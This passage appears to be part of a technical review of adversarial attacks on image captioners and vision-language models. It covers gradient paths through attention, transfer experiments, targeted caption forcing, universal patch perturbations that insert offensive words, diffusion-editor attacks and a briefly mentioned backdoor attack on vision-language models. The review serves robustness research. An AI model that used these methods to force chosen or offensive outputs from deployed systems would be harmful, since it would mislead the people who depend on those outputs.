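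The captioner learned the gate from ordinary caption training, without being given labels for which words are visual, and the results mostly match intuition. Lu and colleagues use 1 − β to measure how much a word depends on the image. It was above 0.9 for words like "red", "woman" and "snowboard", and low for "of" and "the". It was also fairly low for "phone", which usually follows "cell". The value for a word can vary with its position. "A" depends heavily on the image at the start of a caption, where the captioner has to determine whether there is one object or several, but much less in "on a table".

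The sentinel also improved the captions. On COCO, the captioner's BLEU-4 score was 0.332 with the sentinel and 0.304 with spatial attention alone.

### What the sentinel means for an attacker

At β = 0.9, the regions contribute only a tenth of what they would contribute with the gate fully open. It is tempting to conclude that the attacker's influence over that word also falls to a tenth. The equations show why it doesn't. A small change to the image changes the quantity that determines the word, ĉ + h, by approximately

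(1 − β)Δc + βΔs + (s − c)Δβ + Δh

where Δ marks the change in each part.

- **(1 − β)Δc** is the direct path from the regions to the word. At β = 0.9 only a tenth of the change in c gets through.
- **βΔs** is the path through the sentinel, which also depends on the image. At every step, the decoder's input x contains the current word and a global image feature, computed from the average of all 49 regions. This path gets stronger as β rises.
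- **(s − c)Δβ** is the effect of moving the gate. Differentiating the softmax shows that Δβ is proportional to β(1 − β), which is 0.25 at β = 0.5 and 0.09 at β = 0.9. A nearly closed gate is harder to move, but not fixed.
- **Δh** is the change in the decoder's hidden state, which also receives the global image feature at every step. The gate doesn't reduce it at all.

An attacker could also try to open the gate first by lowering β. The ratio β/(1 − β) equals the exponential of the sentinel's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the regions' scores. Lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore requires the sentinel's score to fall by log 9, or about 2.2, relative to the regions' scores. This would make the direct path five times as strong.

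The sentinel's effect also depends on the target caption. An attacker who wants "cat" instead of "bird" is changing a word for which the gate is normally wide open. Words with a nearly closed gate mostly follow from their neighbours, so the attacker may not need to force them once the visual words are in place. The sentinel should hinder the attack mainly when the target breaks a common phrase, such as "a red stop light" where the captioner strongly expects "sign".

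These conclusions are derived rather than measured, and nobody appears to have published an attack on this captioner. The closest evidence comes from training, where Lu and colleagues found that without the sentinel, attention for the word "of" spread around the edges of the image. They argue that a low 1 − β keeps the resulting noisy gradient out of the attention module. A low 1 − β would also shrink an attacker's gradient along the same path. To test whether that matters, someone could attack the captioner one word at a time and compare the perturbations needed for words with high and low β.

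### Do attacks transfer to a captioner with attention?

Chen and colleagues tested whether adversarial images made for Show-and-Tell also fool Show-Attend-and-Tell. They attacked 1,000 images with chosen target captions, kept the adversarial images that made Show-and-Tell produce the exact target, and gave these to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They repeated this with different values of the trade-off constant c and of the margin in the hinge loss.

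They then scored the second captioner's output against two sentences: its own caption for the clean image, and the attacker's target. A successful transfer should give a low score for the clean caption and a high one for the target. Some of their METEOR results, with L2 on the −1-to-1 scale, were:

| c | Margin | Average L2 | Similarity to clean caption | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
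| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.3 | 0.139 | 0.180 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 11.0 | 0.110 | 0.228 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.8 | 0.110 | 0.232 |

With the smallest perturbations, the captions stayed closer to the original than to the target. With larger ones, they were closer to the target. The best score was 0.232, not far below the 0.300 similarity between the two captioners' outputs on clean images. In one example, Show-and-Tell captioned a photo of a bathroom "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned it "A man on a surfboard in the air".

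The drawback is a larger perturbation. Its L2 norm of 21.8 is about ten times the average in the ordinary attack on Show-and-Tell, and corresponds to a typical change of about five levels out of 255. A perturbation this large seems unnecessary, since a margin of 5 did almost as well with one half the size.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention and the choice of encoder and decoder don't significantly affect robustness, but their experiment can't show this because both captioners used an Inception-v3 encoder, with parameters that differed only because of fine-tuning. A perturbation that makes this encoder produce surfboard-like features would probably affect any decoder attached to it. The experiment shows that attention doesn't block such features, but not whether a captioner with attention needs a larger or smaller perturbation when the attacker targets it directly, which they didn't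 try.

They also looked at the attention weights for three of the transferred images. The weights matched what a person would look at for each word in the clean photos but were badly misaligned in the adversarial ones. We would expect this from the equations, because the scores depend on the region features that the perturbation has corrupted.

Other researchers have described transfer between captioners as poor. Xu, Wu and colleagues took adversarial images made for one of three captioners and tested them on the others, which almost never produced the exact target caption. The success rate was at most 0.1% from Show-and-Tell to the two captioners with attention, and at most 2.3% for any pair. In *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) also say that earlier attacks transfer badly, and blame losses that consider only the final words and ignore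 the image features.

These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because "A man on a surfboard in the air" would fail an exact match. Chen and colleagues also raised c and the margin to improve transfer. We can't learn much about attention from either experiment, though. Xu, Wu and colleagues found exact transfer rates of only 2.3% in one direction and 0.2% in the other, even between the two captioners that both had attention and the same type of encoder.

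### Attacking both designs directly

The direct comparison comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues, who ran the same attacks against Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, a captioner with attention that was trained by reinforcement learning. Their main paper compares captioners with different encoders, but their supplement adds a version of Show-and-Tell with the same ResNet-101 encoder as the other two. The success rates for complete target captions were:

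| Captioner | Encoder | Attention | Success, EM | Success, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | ResNet-101 | Yes | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| SCST | ResNet-101 | Yes | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Show-and-Tell | Inception-v3 | No | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| Show-and-Tell | ResNet-101 | No | 34.3% | 36.6% |

The different encoders don't explain the gap between 99.3% and 44.0%, because giving Show-and-Tell the same type of encoder made the gap wider (last row). Smaller perturbations don't explain the failures either. For EM, the average L2 was 4.97 on this version of Show-and-Tell and 4.28 on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

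Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the image enters the decoder. In Show-and-Tell, it enters only before the first word, so the gradient for the seventh word passes back through six more decoder steps than the gradient for the first, and it can weaken at each one. If each step kept 80% of the gradient's size, 26% would be left after six. In Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, the image enters at every step, so the gradient for each word has a short path back to the pixels.

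When attack success on Show-and-Tell was measured separately for each of the first seven word positions, it fell towards the end of the caption. This fits the explanation that gradients are weaker for later words. But early mistakes disrupt the words after them, so the attack would fail more often on later words even if their gradients were just as strong.

A more basic problem with crediting attention is that Show-Attend-and-Tell differs from Show-and-Tell in at least three ways: it receives the image at every step, it uses a grid of features instead of a single list, and it weights the grid by attention. A captioner could receive the image at every step without attention. The missing experiment would fix all the attention weights at the same value, retrain the captioner, and attack it again. If attack success stayed near 99%, the repeated input would be responsible and the attention weights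 wouldn't matter much. By the same reasoning, the captioner with the visual sentinel should be easy to attack, because its decoder also receives an image feature at every step.

The gap also depends on the attacker's effort. Show-and-Fool searched over c and succeeded 95.8% of the time, whereas Xu, Wu and colleagues used one fixed setting. Suitable perturbations therefore exist for nearly every image on Show-and-Tell as well, at least for the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues attacked. The comparison measures how easily a fixed search finds them. Leaving out attention protects a captioner very little if an attacker can remove the benefit with a few more minutes of computing.

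Attention seems to affect where the perturbation goes. In the supplement, the perturbations for Show-and-Tell cover the whole image, while those for the two captioners with attention are concentrated in certain areas. If the attention weights are held fixed, the effect of region i on the context is proportional to its weight αᵢ. All else equal, a region with a weight of 0.60 passes back a gradient 30 times as large as one with a weight of 0.02.

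Xu, Wu and colleagues examined two adversarial images in detail and found that most of the strongly attended points lay in the perturbed areas. They caution that no simple formula connects attention to the perturbation, because gradients from other words also arrive through the LSTM's memory. The attention maps they show are for the adversarial images, so it is unclear whether the attack placed its changes where attention already was or drew attention to the changes.

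### Keeping the regions and changing their captions

Some captioners more strictly separate locating things from describing them. DenseCap proposes 1,000 rectangular regions, ranks them by confidence, and writes a short caption for each. There was some reason to hope that this separation would help against attacks, because other researchers had found that adversarial examples made for classifiers didn't fool object detectors, which also have to locate things.

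Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, tested this on DenseCap with full knowledge of the model. DenseCap's training loss has five terms, four for finding the regions and one for writing the captions. They kept the correct regions for each photo but replaced every caption with the same target. They then changed the photo to reduce the whole loss, with a penalty on the size of the change, so that DenseCap would still find the right regions but give them the wrong caption.

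Attention made captioners both easier and harder to fool. In one photo, DenseCap still put boxes around the plates but labelled all of them "a window on a building". When the attackers tried several targets on another photo, the top region stayed around the same tree in four of the five versions, but its caption changed to match the target.

They ran two large tests, one with five target captions on 1,000 photos and the other with 1,000 target captions on five photos. They report success for 99.65% of the photo-caption pairs in the first and 97.24% in the second. A pair counted as a success if at least one of DenseCap's five highest-confidence captions had a METEOR score above 0.15 against the target.

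This criterion is loose. The attacks that Show-and-Fool counted as failures had an average METEOR of 0.258 at c = 1, so most of them might have passed here. Results were much lower when Xu, Chen and colleagues required the exact target. In their first test, on average, more than 30% of the top predictions matched for each of the five targets, and the most confident caption matched exactly more than half the time for three of them.

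The difficulty also depended on the target sentence. All 17 failures in the first test had the target "white clouds in blue sky". Xu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures occur partly because it is hard to make an LSTM-type decoder produce an exact caption, and partly because randomness within DenseCap can give different results on the same image.

Even if we ignore the looser measure, the experiment shows that correct boxes are no evidence of correct captions. A system that checked only whether DenseCap had found the objects would have missed the attack. But the boxes stayed in place because the attackers designed their loss to keep them there, so the result doesn't mean that localisation is hard to disturb. In the same paper, attacks on models that answer questions about images moved the attention maps as well.

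### Using attention to choose which pixels to change

An attacker can also use attention to help choose which pixels to change. *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) changes only a few hundred pixels, chosen with the help of attention scores, and finds their new colours without gradients. The attack is untargeted and aims to make the caption score as badly as possible against the captions that people wrote for the photo.

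The attack first runs the photo through a captioner with attention, such as Show-Attend-and-Tell, and adds up each pixel's attention scores over all the words. It keeps the half of the pixels with the highest totals. A variant combines the top pixels for each word, but words like "a" and "in" add parts of the background.

To choose pixels within this area and colours for them, Li and colleagues use differential evolution, a search method that works with a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colour changes. The search makes new candidates from three existing ones:

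new = a + λ(b − d)

With λ = 0.5, if the three candidates change a pixel's red value by 10, 40 and 20 levels, the new one changes it by 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 20. The attack then runs the captioner on the altered photo and keeps the new candidate if the caption's BLEU score is lower than before. The attack needs only the captioner's output. Li and colleagues found little benefit beyond five rounds.

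They attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell by changing 500 pixels and BLIP, a more recent captioner that takes larger images, by changing 1,000. Each colour value could change by up to 50 levels out of 255. The changed pixels cover a small part of the picture, but the perturbation is not small: changing 500 pixels by the full amount gives an L2 norm of 7.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with an average of 4.3 for the EM attack that forced exact captions on the same design.

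The table shows how far each attack lowered the BLEU scores on COCO. BLEU-2 counts only single words and pairs of words.

| Attack | Show-Attend-and-Tell, BLEU-2 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, BLEU-4 | BLIP, BLEU-2 | BLIP, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICAttack | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Same search, random pixels | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.062 |
| EM | 0.177 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Show-and-Fool | 0.163 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.033 |
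| One pixel | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU-4 score on clean photos was 0.250, so AICAttack roughly halved it. BLIP started at 0.266 and lost about a quarter.

Compared with choosing pixels at random, using attention to choose them added 0.009 to the drop in BLEU-2 and 0.001 to the drop in BLEU-4 on Show-Attend-and-Tell. On BLIP, it added 0.031 for BLEU-2 and 0.004 for BLEU-4. Li and colleagues give no margins of error. Almost all of the damage to Show-Attend-and-Tell came from changing hundreds of pixels strongly, regardless of where they were.

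One likely reason is that the attack keeps half of the image, so a random choice lands in the same area half the time. But Li and colleagues found that narrowing the area generally weakened the attack, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the highest attention scores marked the pixels most vulnerable to attack.

Attention scores are also coarse. In Lu and colleagues' captioner, each weight covers a 32-by-32-pixel square of a 224-by-224 image. They compared the area that received attention for an object's name with the box people drew around the object. On average, the overlap was only 37% of the total area the two covered.

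The comparison with the older attacks is less reliable. Show-and-Fool and EM force captions about unrelated scenes, which should bring BLEU-4 close to zero when they work. Here they removed less than half of Show-Attend-and-Tell's score, which suggests that Li and colleagues ran them with tight limits or poor settings. Li and colleagues also don't explain why AICAttack lowers Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU-1 score by 12.7 points out of 100 in the main results, but by 59.1 points in a later experiment on a version trained on the full COCO training set.

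Li and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, which is fair for BLIP if the attention scores come from a different captioner. But when the target is Show-Attend-and-Tell, the attention weights are internal to the model, so the attacker would need access to them or a similar captioner to use instead.

Attackers can manipulate a captioner's attention weights. In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) designed a printed patch for a person to wear in front of a camera. They reasoned that the patch might have little effect if the captioner attended to other parts of the scene, so they trained the patch to draw attention to itself.

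## What do generative networks add to captioning and to attacks on it?

Most of the captioners attacked so far were trained to raise the probability of human-written captions, and most of the attacks optimised one image at a time. Researchers have used generative networks to change both. Some trained captioners as GANs to get more varied sentences. Others trained generators to make perturbations, which in one comparison cut the time per image from 44 seconds to half a second. More recently, attackers have used diffusion editors to make changes that people can see but have little reason to suspect.

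### Why captioners repeat themselves

In *Speaking the Same Language*, Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) gave an ordinary captioner four different skiing photos, and it described them all as "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope".

Suppose that four in ten human captions for such photos use that sentence and the other six are all different. A captioner that learns these proportions perfectly gives the common sentence a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1, so a search for the most probable sentence returns the common one every time. Dai, Fidler and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN*, point out a similar effect within sentences, where a captioner that has written the start of a common phrase will probably finish it.

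The usual scores hide the problem because they also reward common phrases. CIDEr compares word sequences, as BLEU does, but gives less weight to sequences that occur in many captions. On COCO, the ordinary captioner in this second paper got a CIDEr score of 1.020, while human captions got 0.849.

### Getting a learning signal through words

An image generator learns from a gradient that passes from the discriminator back through the generated picture. A captioner chooses a word at each step, which breaks this path. Raising the probability of "puppy" from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the chosen word unchanged, so the discriminator's score stays the same and the gradient is zero. Attackers who use teacher forcing avoid this problem because they already know the words they want.

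Dai, Fidler and colleagues used policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. It treats each word as an action and the discriminator's score for the finished sentence as the reward, so it needs no gradient through the words. Their discriminator turns the image and the sentence into feature vectors and converts their dot product into a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores of human captions for the image and lowers the scores of generated captions and of human captions for other images. Without the captions for other images, the captioner could get a high score with a natural sentence about the wrong picture.

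The score exists only for complete sentences, which makes learning slow. They therefore estimated the value V of each partial sentence by letting the captioner finish it 16 times at random and averaging the scores. The gradient for the captioner is then

Σₜ Σ_w ∇π(w | I, z, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁) · V(S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, w)

where π is the captioner's probability for word w and z is a list of random numbers that lets it describe one image in several ways. If the completions of "a man riding" average 0.6 and those of "a man holding" average 0.3, the update favours "riding".

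Shetty and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax approximation instead. To sample a word, a program can add a random number gᵢ, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each word's probability θᵢ and pick the word with the largest sum. The approximation replaces that choice with a softmax:

r′ᵢ = exp((gᵢ + log θᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ + log θⱼ)/τ)

Suppose "dog", "puppy" and "cat" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.4 and 0.1. Adding each random number to the natural log of its word's probability gives −0.31, 0.20 and −2.20, so the captioner outputs "puppy", which has the highest sum. At τ = 0.5, the value they used, the softmax gives 0.26, 0.73 and 0.01. The discriminator receives only the word "puppy", but training computes the gradient as if it had received this mixture, which changes smoothly with the probabilities.

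Their discriminator also evaluates five captions for an image together. It measures how far each caption is from the image and how far the captions are from one another, so it can reject a set of five nearly identical captions.

### What GAN training gained and lost

Shetty and colleagues generated five captions for each of 5,000 COCO test images and measured METEOR on the best caption for each. Sampling, unlike beam search, picks words at random according to their probabilities.

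| Source of captions | Different words used | Captions not in training data | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner, beam search | 1,085 | 44% | 0.272 |
| Ordinary captioner, sampling | 1,460 | 55% | 0.265 |
| GAN captioner, beam search | 2,176 | 73% | 0.239 |
| GAN captioner, sampling | 2,671 | 80% | 0.236 |
| People | 7,253 | 95% | – |

GAN training doubled the captioner's vocabulary but lowered its METEOR score. The lower score seems to reflect unusual wording more than mistakes. When five judges compared beam-search captions for each of 482 photos, a majority preferred the GAN caption for 36.9% of the photos and the ordinary one for 34.8%. Sampling from the ordinary captioner also added some of this variety while barely lowering METEOR, so part of that captioner's repetition comes from beam search.

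Whether adversarial training makes captions more varied also depends on how many captions the discriminator judges at once. In a version with a weaker encoder, the captioner's vocabulary was 1,367 words with likelihood training. It fell to 812 with a discriminator that judged one caption at a time and rose to 1,810 with one that judged five at once.

Dai, Fidler and colleagues collected about 3,000 comparisons from 30 people, who preferred the GAN captions to the ordinary ones 61% of the time. Against human captions, the GAN captioner won 24% of the comparisons and the ordinary one 9%. On COCO, the GAN captioner's CIDEr score was 0.795, close to the human score, while the ordinary captioner's was 1.020. On Flickr30k, a smaller dataset, the GAN captions scored 0.202, the ordinary ones 0.767 and the human ones 0.627. More human-like wording could explain the GAN captioner's lower score on COCO,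 but not a score so far below the human one on Flickr30k.

They also used each generated caption to search for its photo among 5,000 others. The discriminator used to train the GAN captioner ranked the right photo in the top ten for 56% of GAN captions and 29% of ordinary ones. When each captioner instead ranked the photos by its own probabilities, the figures were 42% and 40%, so most of the apparent advantage came from using that discriminator to rank them. The main errors they found were wrong details, such as a yellow hat described as red or three people counted as four. They suggest that the training data contains too few examples of each detail, and that rewarding variety leads the captioner to include details anyway.

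Neither group tested its captioner on perturbed images. Chen, Xu and their colleagues attacked captioners trained in other ways, as did the attackers described below, so these experiments don't show whether GAN training makes a captioner harder to fool. There is little reason to expect it would, because the discriminator, like the one in an image GAN, scores only what the captioner produces from clean photos. SCST, which was also trained by policy gradient but with an ordinary caption score as the reward, was among the easiest captioners to attack. The captioner of Shetty and colleagues receives the image at every step, as SCST does, which may make it easy to attack too. A larger vocabulary might even help an attacker, because the captioner can write more of the sentences the attacker might want.

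### Copying the features of another photo

The targeted attacks by Chen, Xu and their colleagues need access to the decoder. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. A decoder receives only the encoder's features, so if a perturbed photo of a street had exactly the same features as a photo of a dog, any decoder would caption the two photos alike. The attacker therefore needs only the encoder, which is often a public network, and a target photo with a suitable caption.

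The attack trains a generator in four steps, which it repeats:

1. The generator turns a fixed list of 100 random numbers into a perturbation with values between −1 and 1.
2. The attack multiplies the perturbation by a constant ε, adds it to the source photo and clips the result to the valid range.
3. A pretrained classification network without its final layers computes features for the perturbed photo and the target photo.
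4. The gradient of the squared distance between the two feature lists gives an improved perturbation, and the generator's parameters change to bring its output closer to this.

If each image had only three features, the source photo might have (5, 0, 1) and the target (0, 4, 1), so the squared distance between them would be 41. A perturbation that moves the source to (1, 3, 1) reduces that distance to 2, and the decoder would then probably write a caption close to the target's.

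Aafaq and colleagues call this a GAN and describe the pretrained network as its discriminator, but the two networks don't compete, because the discriminator is fixed and only measures distance. The random input is also fixed, so a trained generator has only one output. As described, the same perturbation has to work on every photo of the source class, such as all photos of buses.

The captioner's sentence for the target photo served as the target caption. The share of exact matches grew with ε (L2 is on the −1-to-1 scale):

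| ε | Show-and-Tell, exact match | Average L2 | Show-Attend-and-Tell, exact match | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 1.76 | 39.3% | 4.53 |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 2.95 | 49.7% | 4.44 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 4.84 | 57.2% | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 6.56 | 66.7% | 10.65 |

Show-and-Fool reached a much higher 95.8% on Show-and-Tell, but it used the decoder and made a new perturbation for each photo. Under the loose success threshold that Xu, Chen and colleagues used for DenseCap, a METEOR score above 0.15, the rates at ε = 0.3 rise to 90.1% and 95.3%.

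These results also help explain why attention seemed to make captioners easier to attack. Xu, Wu and colleagues found a large gap between Show-and-Tell and the attention-based Show-Attend-and-Tell, but it almost disappears when the attack skips the decoder. Aafaq and colleagues explain that their gradient doesn't have to pass back through the decoder's steps. This supports the idea that Show-and-Tell seemed safer mainly because perturbations that fool it are harder to find. The comparison isn't exact, because the successful perturbations were larger on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

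The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places. The text reports success rates of 39.3% to 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but in the tables that range belongs to Show-Attend-and-Tell. The largest ε is 0.25 in the table captions but 0.3 in the columns. A comparison with earlier attacks lists a 66.7% success rate and an L2 of 6.56 for Show-and-Tell, but the 66.7% is from Show-Attend-and-Tell, and the correct rate is 64.1%.

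The earlier attacks in that comparison are the two label attacks from the Show-and-Fool paper, which succeeded at most 34.5% of the time even though one related word in the caption counted as success. Aafaq and colleagues tried to imitate another photo's inner features and counted only that photo's exact caption as success. Their criterion is stricter, so imitating features probably does work better than changing the label, but the numbers don't measure how much better.

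The abstract describes the attack as highly transferable. In the experiments, it transfers between decoders when the attacker knows the encoder, which is easier than transferring to an unknown encoder. This is still useful to an attacker because developers reuse encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies the same idea to current models and saves time by computing gradients only through the image encoder.

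Other attacks reuse one perturbation far more widely. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) presents a universal attack that changes 7 of an image's 577 patches and makes transformer captioners produce a chosen caption 94–96% of the time.

### A generator that works on any photo

For an untargeted attack, Wu and colleagues trained a generator that takes a photo as input and makes a different perturbation for each one. After training on 6,000 photos, the generator can perturb a new photo in one pass, whereas Show-and-Fool needs about 1,000 steps.

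The training combines three losses. The feature loss is the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the clean and perturbed photos, and reducing it pushes the features apart. The matching loss uses two more networks, which map images and captions into a shared space, and moves the perturbed photo away from its correct caption in that space. It compares whole images with whole captions and image regions with single words. The language loss lowers the captioner's probability for the correct caption.

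In a test on Flickr30k, captions for clean photos had a CIDEr score of 0.472. The feature loss alone reduced it to 0.350, the matching loss alone to 0.273 and the language loss alone to 0.268. All three together reduced it to 0.224. BLEU-4 was nearly the same in every case, at 0.167 to 0.172.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator against Show-Attend-and-Tell, then used its perturbations on captioners that were not part of its training. The results below are for one of those captioners, which uses attention and reinforcement learning. Every attack could change each colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255.

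| Attack | CIDEr | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.172 | – |
| Random noise | 1.155 | – |
| Show-and-Fool | 0.887 | 44 s |
| Single gradient step | 0.878 | 0.1 s |
| Many gradient steps | 0.942 | 3.5 s |
| Trained generator | 0.735 | 0.5 s |

The generator had the strongest effect. A single gradient step transferred better than many steps and about as well as Show-and-Fool. This fits the paper's explanation that long optimisation on one image overfits to one model. A generator has to find patterns that work on thousands of photos, and these are more likely to work on other captioners.

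The generator takes 43.5 seconds less per image than Show-and-Fool, or about 12 hours less for 1,000 images. These figures exclude the time needed to train it, so it suits an attacker with many images to process. It is only three seconds per image faster than the attack that takes many gradient steps, and its main advantage over that attack is better transfer.

The perturbations have to be fairly large, though. On a Show-Attend-and-Tell model trained on COCO, perturbations limited to 8 levels reduced CIDEr only from 1.021 to 0.925. With a limit of 16 levels it fell to 0.535, and with 32 to 0.104.

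Changing the decoder offered little protection. CIDEr fell from 1.232 to 0.708 on one captioner with a transformer decoder and from 1.165 to 0.777 on another. In a single example, the attack also fooled Tencent's commercial Chinese-language captioning service, which described a puppy on the grass as a man on a woodland path.

The resulting captions were mostly fluent. Forty people each judged the same six captions, and in 220 of the 240 answers they called the sentence grammatical and clear. Xu, Wu and colleagues had argued that untargeted attacks usually produce nonsense. Six captions are too few to settle whether that is true, but they show that an untargeted attack can produce captions that make sense.

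Later attacks target larger models. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) cites AnyAttack, a large-scale attack on vision-language models, and CAVALRY-V, a generator framework for attacking models that process video.

### Using an editor to make the attack

An attacker can change an image visibly, as long as the change looks natural. In *Instruct2Attack*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave a diffusion editor a photo and an instruction such as "make it in snow", then steered the edit so that a classifier would mislabel the result. They tested the attack on object and scene classifiers, not on captioners.

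The editor, InstructPix2Pix, predicts the noise in three ways at each step: without the photo or the instruction (e₀), with the photo only (e_I), and with both (e_IT). The attack combines these as

e₀ + 1.5 α ⊙ (e_I − e₀) + 7.5 β ⊙ (e_IT − e_I)

Here α and β are arrays of 4,096 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each entry in the latent. If they are all 1, the result is an ordinary edit. Setting an entry of β to 0 removes the instruction's direct influence there, and α does the same for the photo. The attack starts with every entry at 1 and adjusts both arrays for up to 200 steps to increase the classifier's error. It also limits how much the picture can differ from the original, as measured by LPIPS, a distance between the features a network computes for two images.

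Liu and colleagues needed suitable editing instructions for thousands of photos, so they used the captioner BLIP-2 to describe each photo and the language model GPT-4 to write an edit that kept the main object. For the caption "two white dogs sitting in a yellow tub", GPT-4 suggested filling the tub with water.

They compared the attack with AutoAttack, a strong noise attack limited to 4 levels out of 255, on 5,000 ImageNet photos. The accuracy of Swin-L, a large transformer classifier, was:

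| Version of Swin-L | Clean photos | AutoAttack | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 78.9% | 59.6% | 5.0% |

Noise works better than the edits on the undefended classifier, but the defence that stops most of the noise does nothing against the edits. The table therefore shows that a classifier can resist small noise and still fail on visible changes. It doesn't show which attack is generally stronger, because an edit can repaint the whole picture while the noise must stay small. Measuring accuracy this way also assumes that every edited picture still shows the original object.

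On 500 photos, the undefended Swin-L scored 82.4% both before and after an ordinary snow edit, but 8.8% after the steered one, so the snow itself didn't cause the errors.

The attack also transferred to a smaller adversarially trained classifier, ResNet-18. Edits made against the adversarially trained Swin-L reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 52.9% on the clean photos to 17.4%. Liu and colleagues report this as a success rate of 82.6%, but that figure includes many photos that ResNet-18 misclassified even without the edits.

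Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, generate misleading pictures directly from text rather than from a source photo. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several attacks that steer a diffusion model at each denoising step. Early in denoising, the picture is mostly noise, so a classifier's response to it is a poor guide for steering. Hu and colleagues therefore estimate a rough version of the finished picture in up to four large steps, then compute the attack's gradient from that estimate.

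Their stricter test counted an error only if the classifier's label fell outside the object's broader category, so calling a canoe another kind of boat did not count. The average success rate across classifiers was 48–57%, depending on the model used to make the pictures. They also asked two vision-language models to choose whether a picture showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The attack succeeded 22% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 35% on Qwen2.5-VL, about twice as often as without the jump ahead. This test seems to have used only about 40 pictures, judging by the percentages, and a choice among four answers is much easier to score than a free caption.

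Attackers and testers also use editors without steering them. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses the editor Step1X-Edit to change objects in photos so that they no longer match the accompanying questions. It uses these mismatched pairs in a backdoor attack, which alters training examples so that the model later misbehaves under a condition the attacker chose. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to write instructions for adding true but irrelevant details to pictures, and GPT-Image2 to carry them out. The edits don't change the correct answer to the question about each picture, so a change in the model's answer suggests that the added details distracted it.

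*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) combines steering with the feature matching that Aafaq and colleagues used. It guides a diffusion model so that a photo's features move closer to those of a target image. The features come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. This is meant to hide the photo's content from vision-language models without visibly changing the photo.

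## Do attacks on captioning still work on current vision-language models?

Attackers can still force words into a caption if they have the model or its image encoder. Without either, they can often spoil the caption, but they seldom get the one they want unless they change the image more heavily. Some newer attacks are designed only to make the caption as long as possible, regardless of its content.

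### What changed in the target

Show-and-Tell processed the image with a convolutional network, in which each layer combines only neighbouring values. BLIP, a captioner from 2022, instead uses a vision transformer, which divides an image of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of features. In each layer, attention can combine a patch's features with those of every other patch, so a few altered patches can affect the features of the whole image.

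Newer vision-language models add a large language model, which writes the caption in reply to a question such as "What is the content of this image?" A connecting module converts the image features into a form the language model can use. Even when the language model is very large, the image often enters through a public encoder, which an attacker can target without attacking the language model. For example, *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA-NeXT as a 72-billion-parameter system with an image encoder from CLIP.

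These models also pick words partly at random, so the same photo can get a different caption each time. An exact match is therefore a poor test of success, and most newer attacks aim for a caption with the attacker's intended meaning.

### One perturbation for every photo

A transformer encoder doesn't stop an attacker who knows the whole model. In the CaptionFool attack, Parekh computes a single perturbation for BLIP that also works on photos it wasn't made for:

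1. BLIP processes a small batch of Flickr photos, and the attack averages the encoder's attention weights to get one score per patch.
2. The attack finds the highest-scoring patches in each photo and keeps the three, five or seven positions that come up most often across the batch.
3. Over 150 steps, it changes the pixels at those positions, identically in every photo, to make a target such as "a picture of a cake" more probable.

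The attacker is solving

minimise over δ: Σₓ loss(x + M ⊙ δ)

where the sum runs over the photos x, and M is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the negative log probability of the target caption, as in *Show-and-Fool*, plus a small term that acts on the encoder's attention.

Parekh then added the perturbation to 50 COCO photos that had played no part in making it. The average success rates were:

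| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless words | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Offensive words | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Offensive slang | 46% | 78% | 95% |

An attack seems to count as successful if the target word appears anywhere in the caption. For the target "bottle", one caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". The fair comparison is therefore with Show-and-Fool's single-keyword attack, which worked 97–99% of the time but needed a new perturbation for each photo. The experiment doesn't show that one perturbation can determine a whole sentence.

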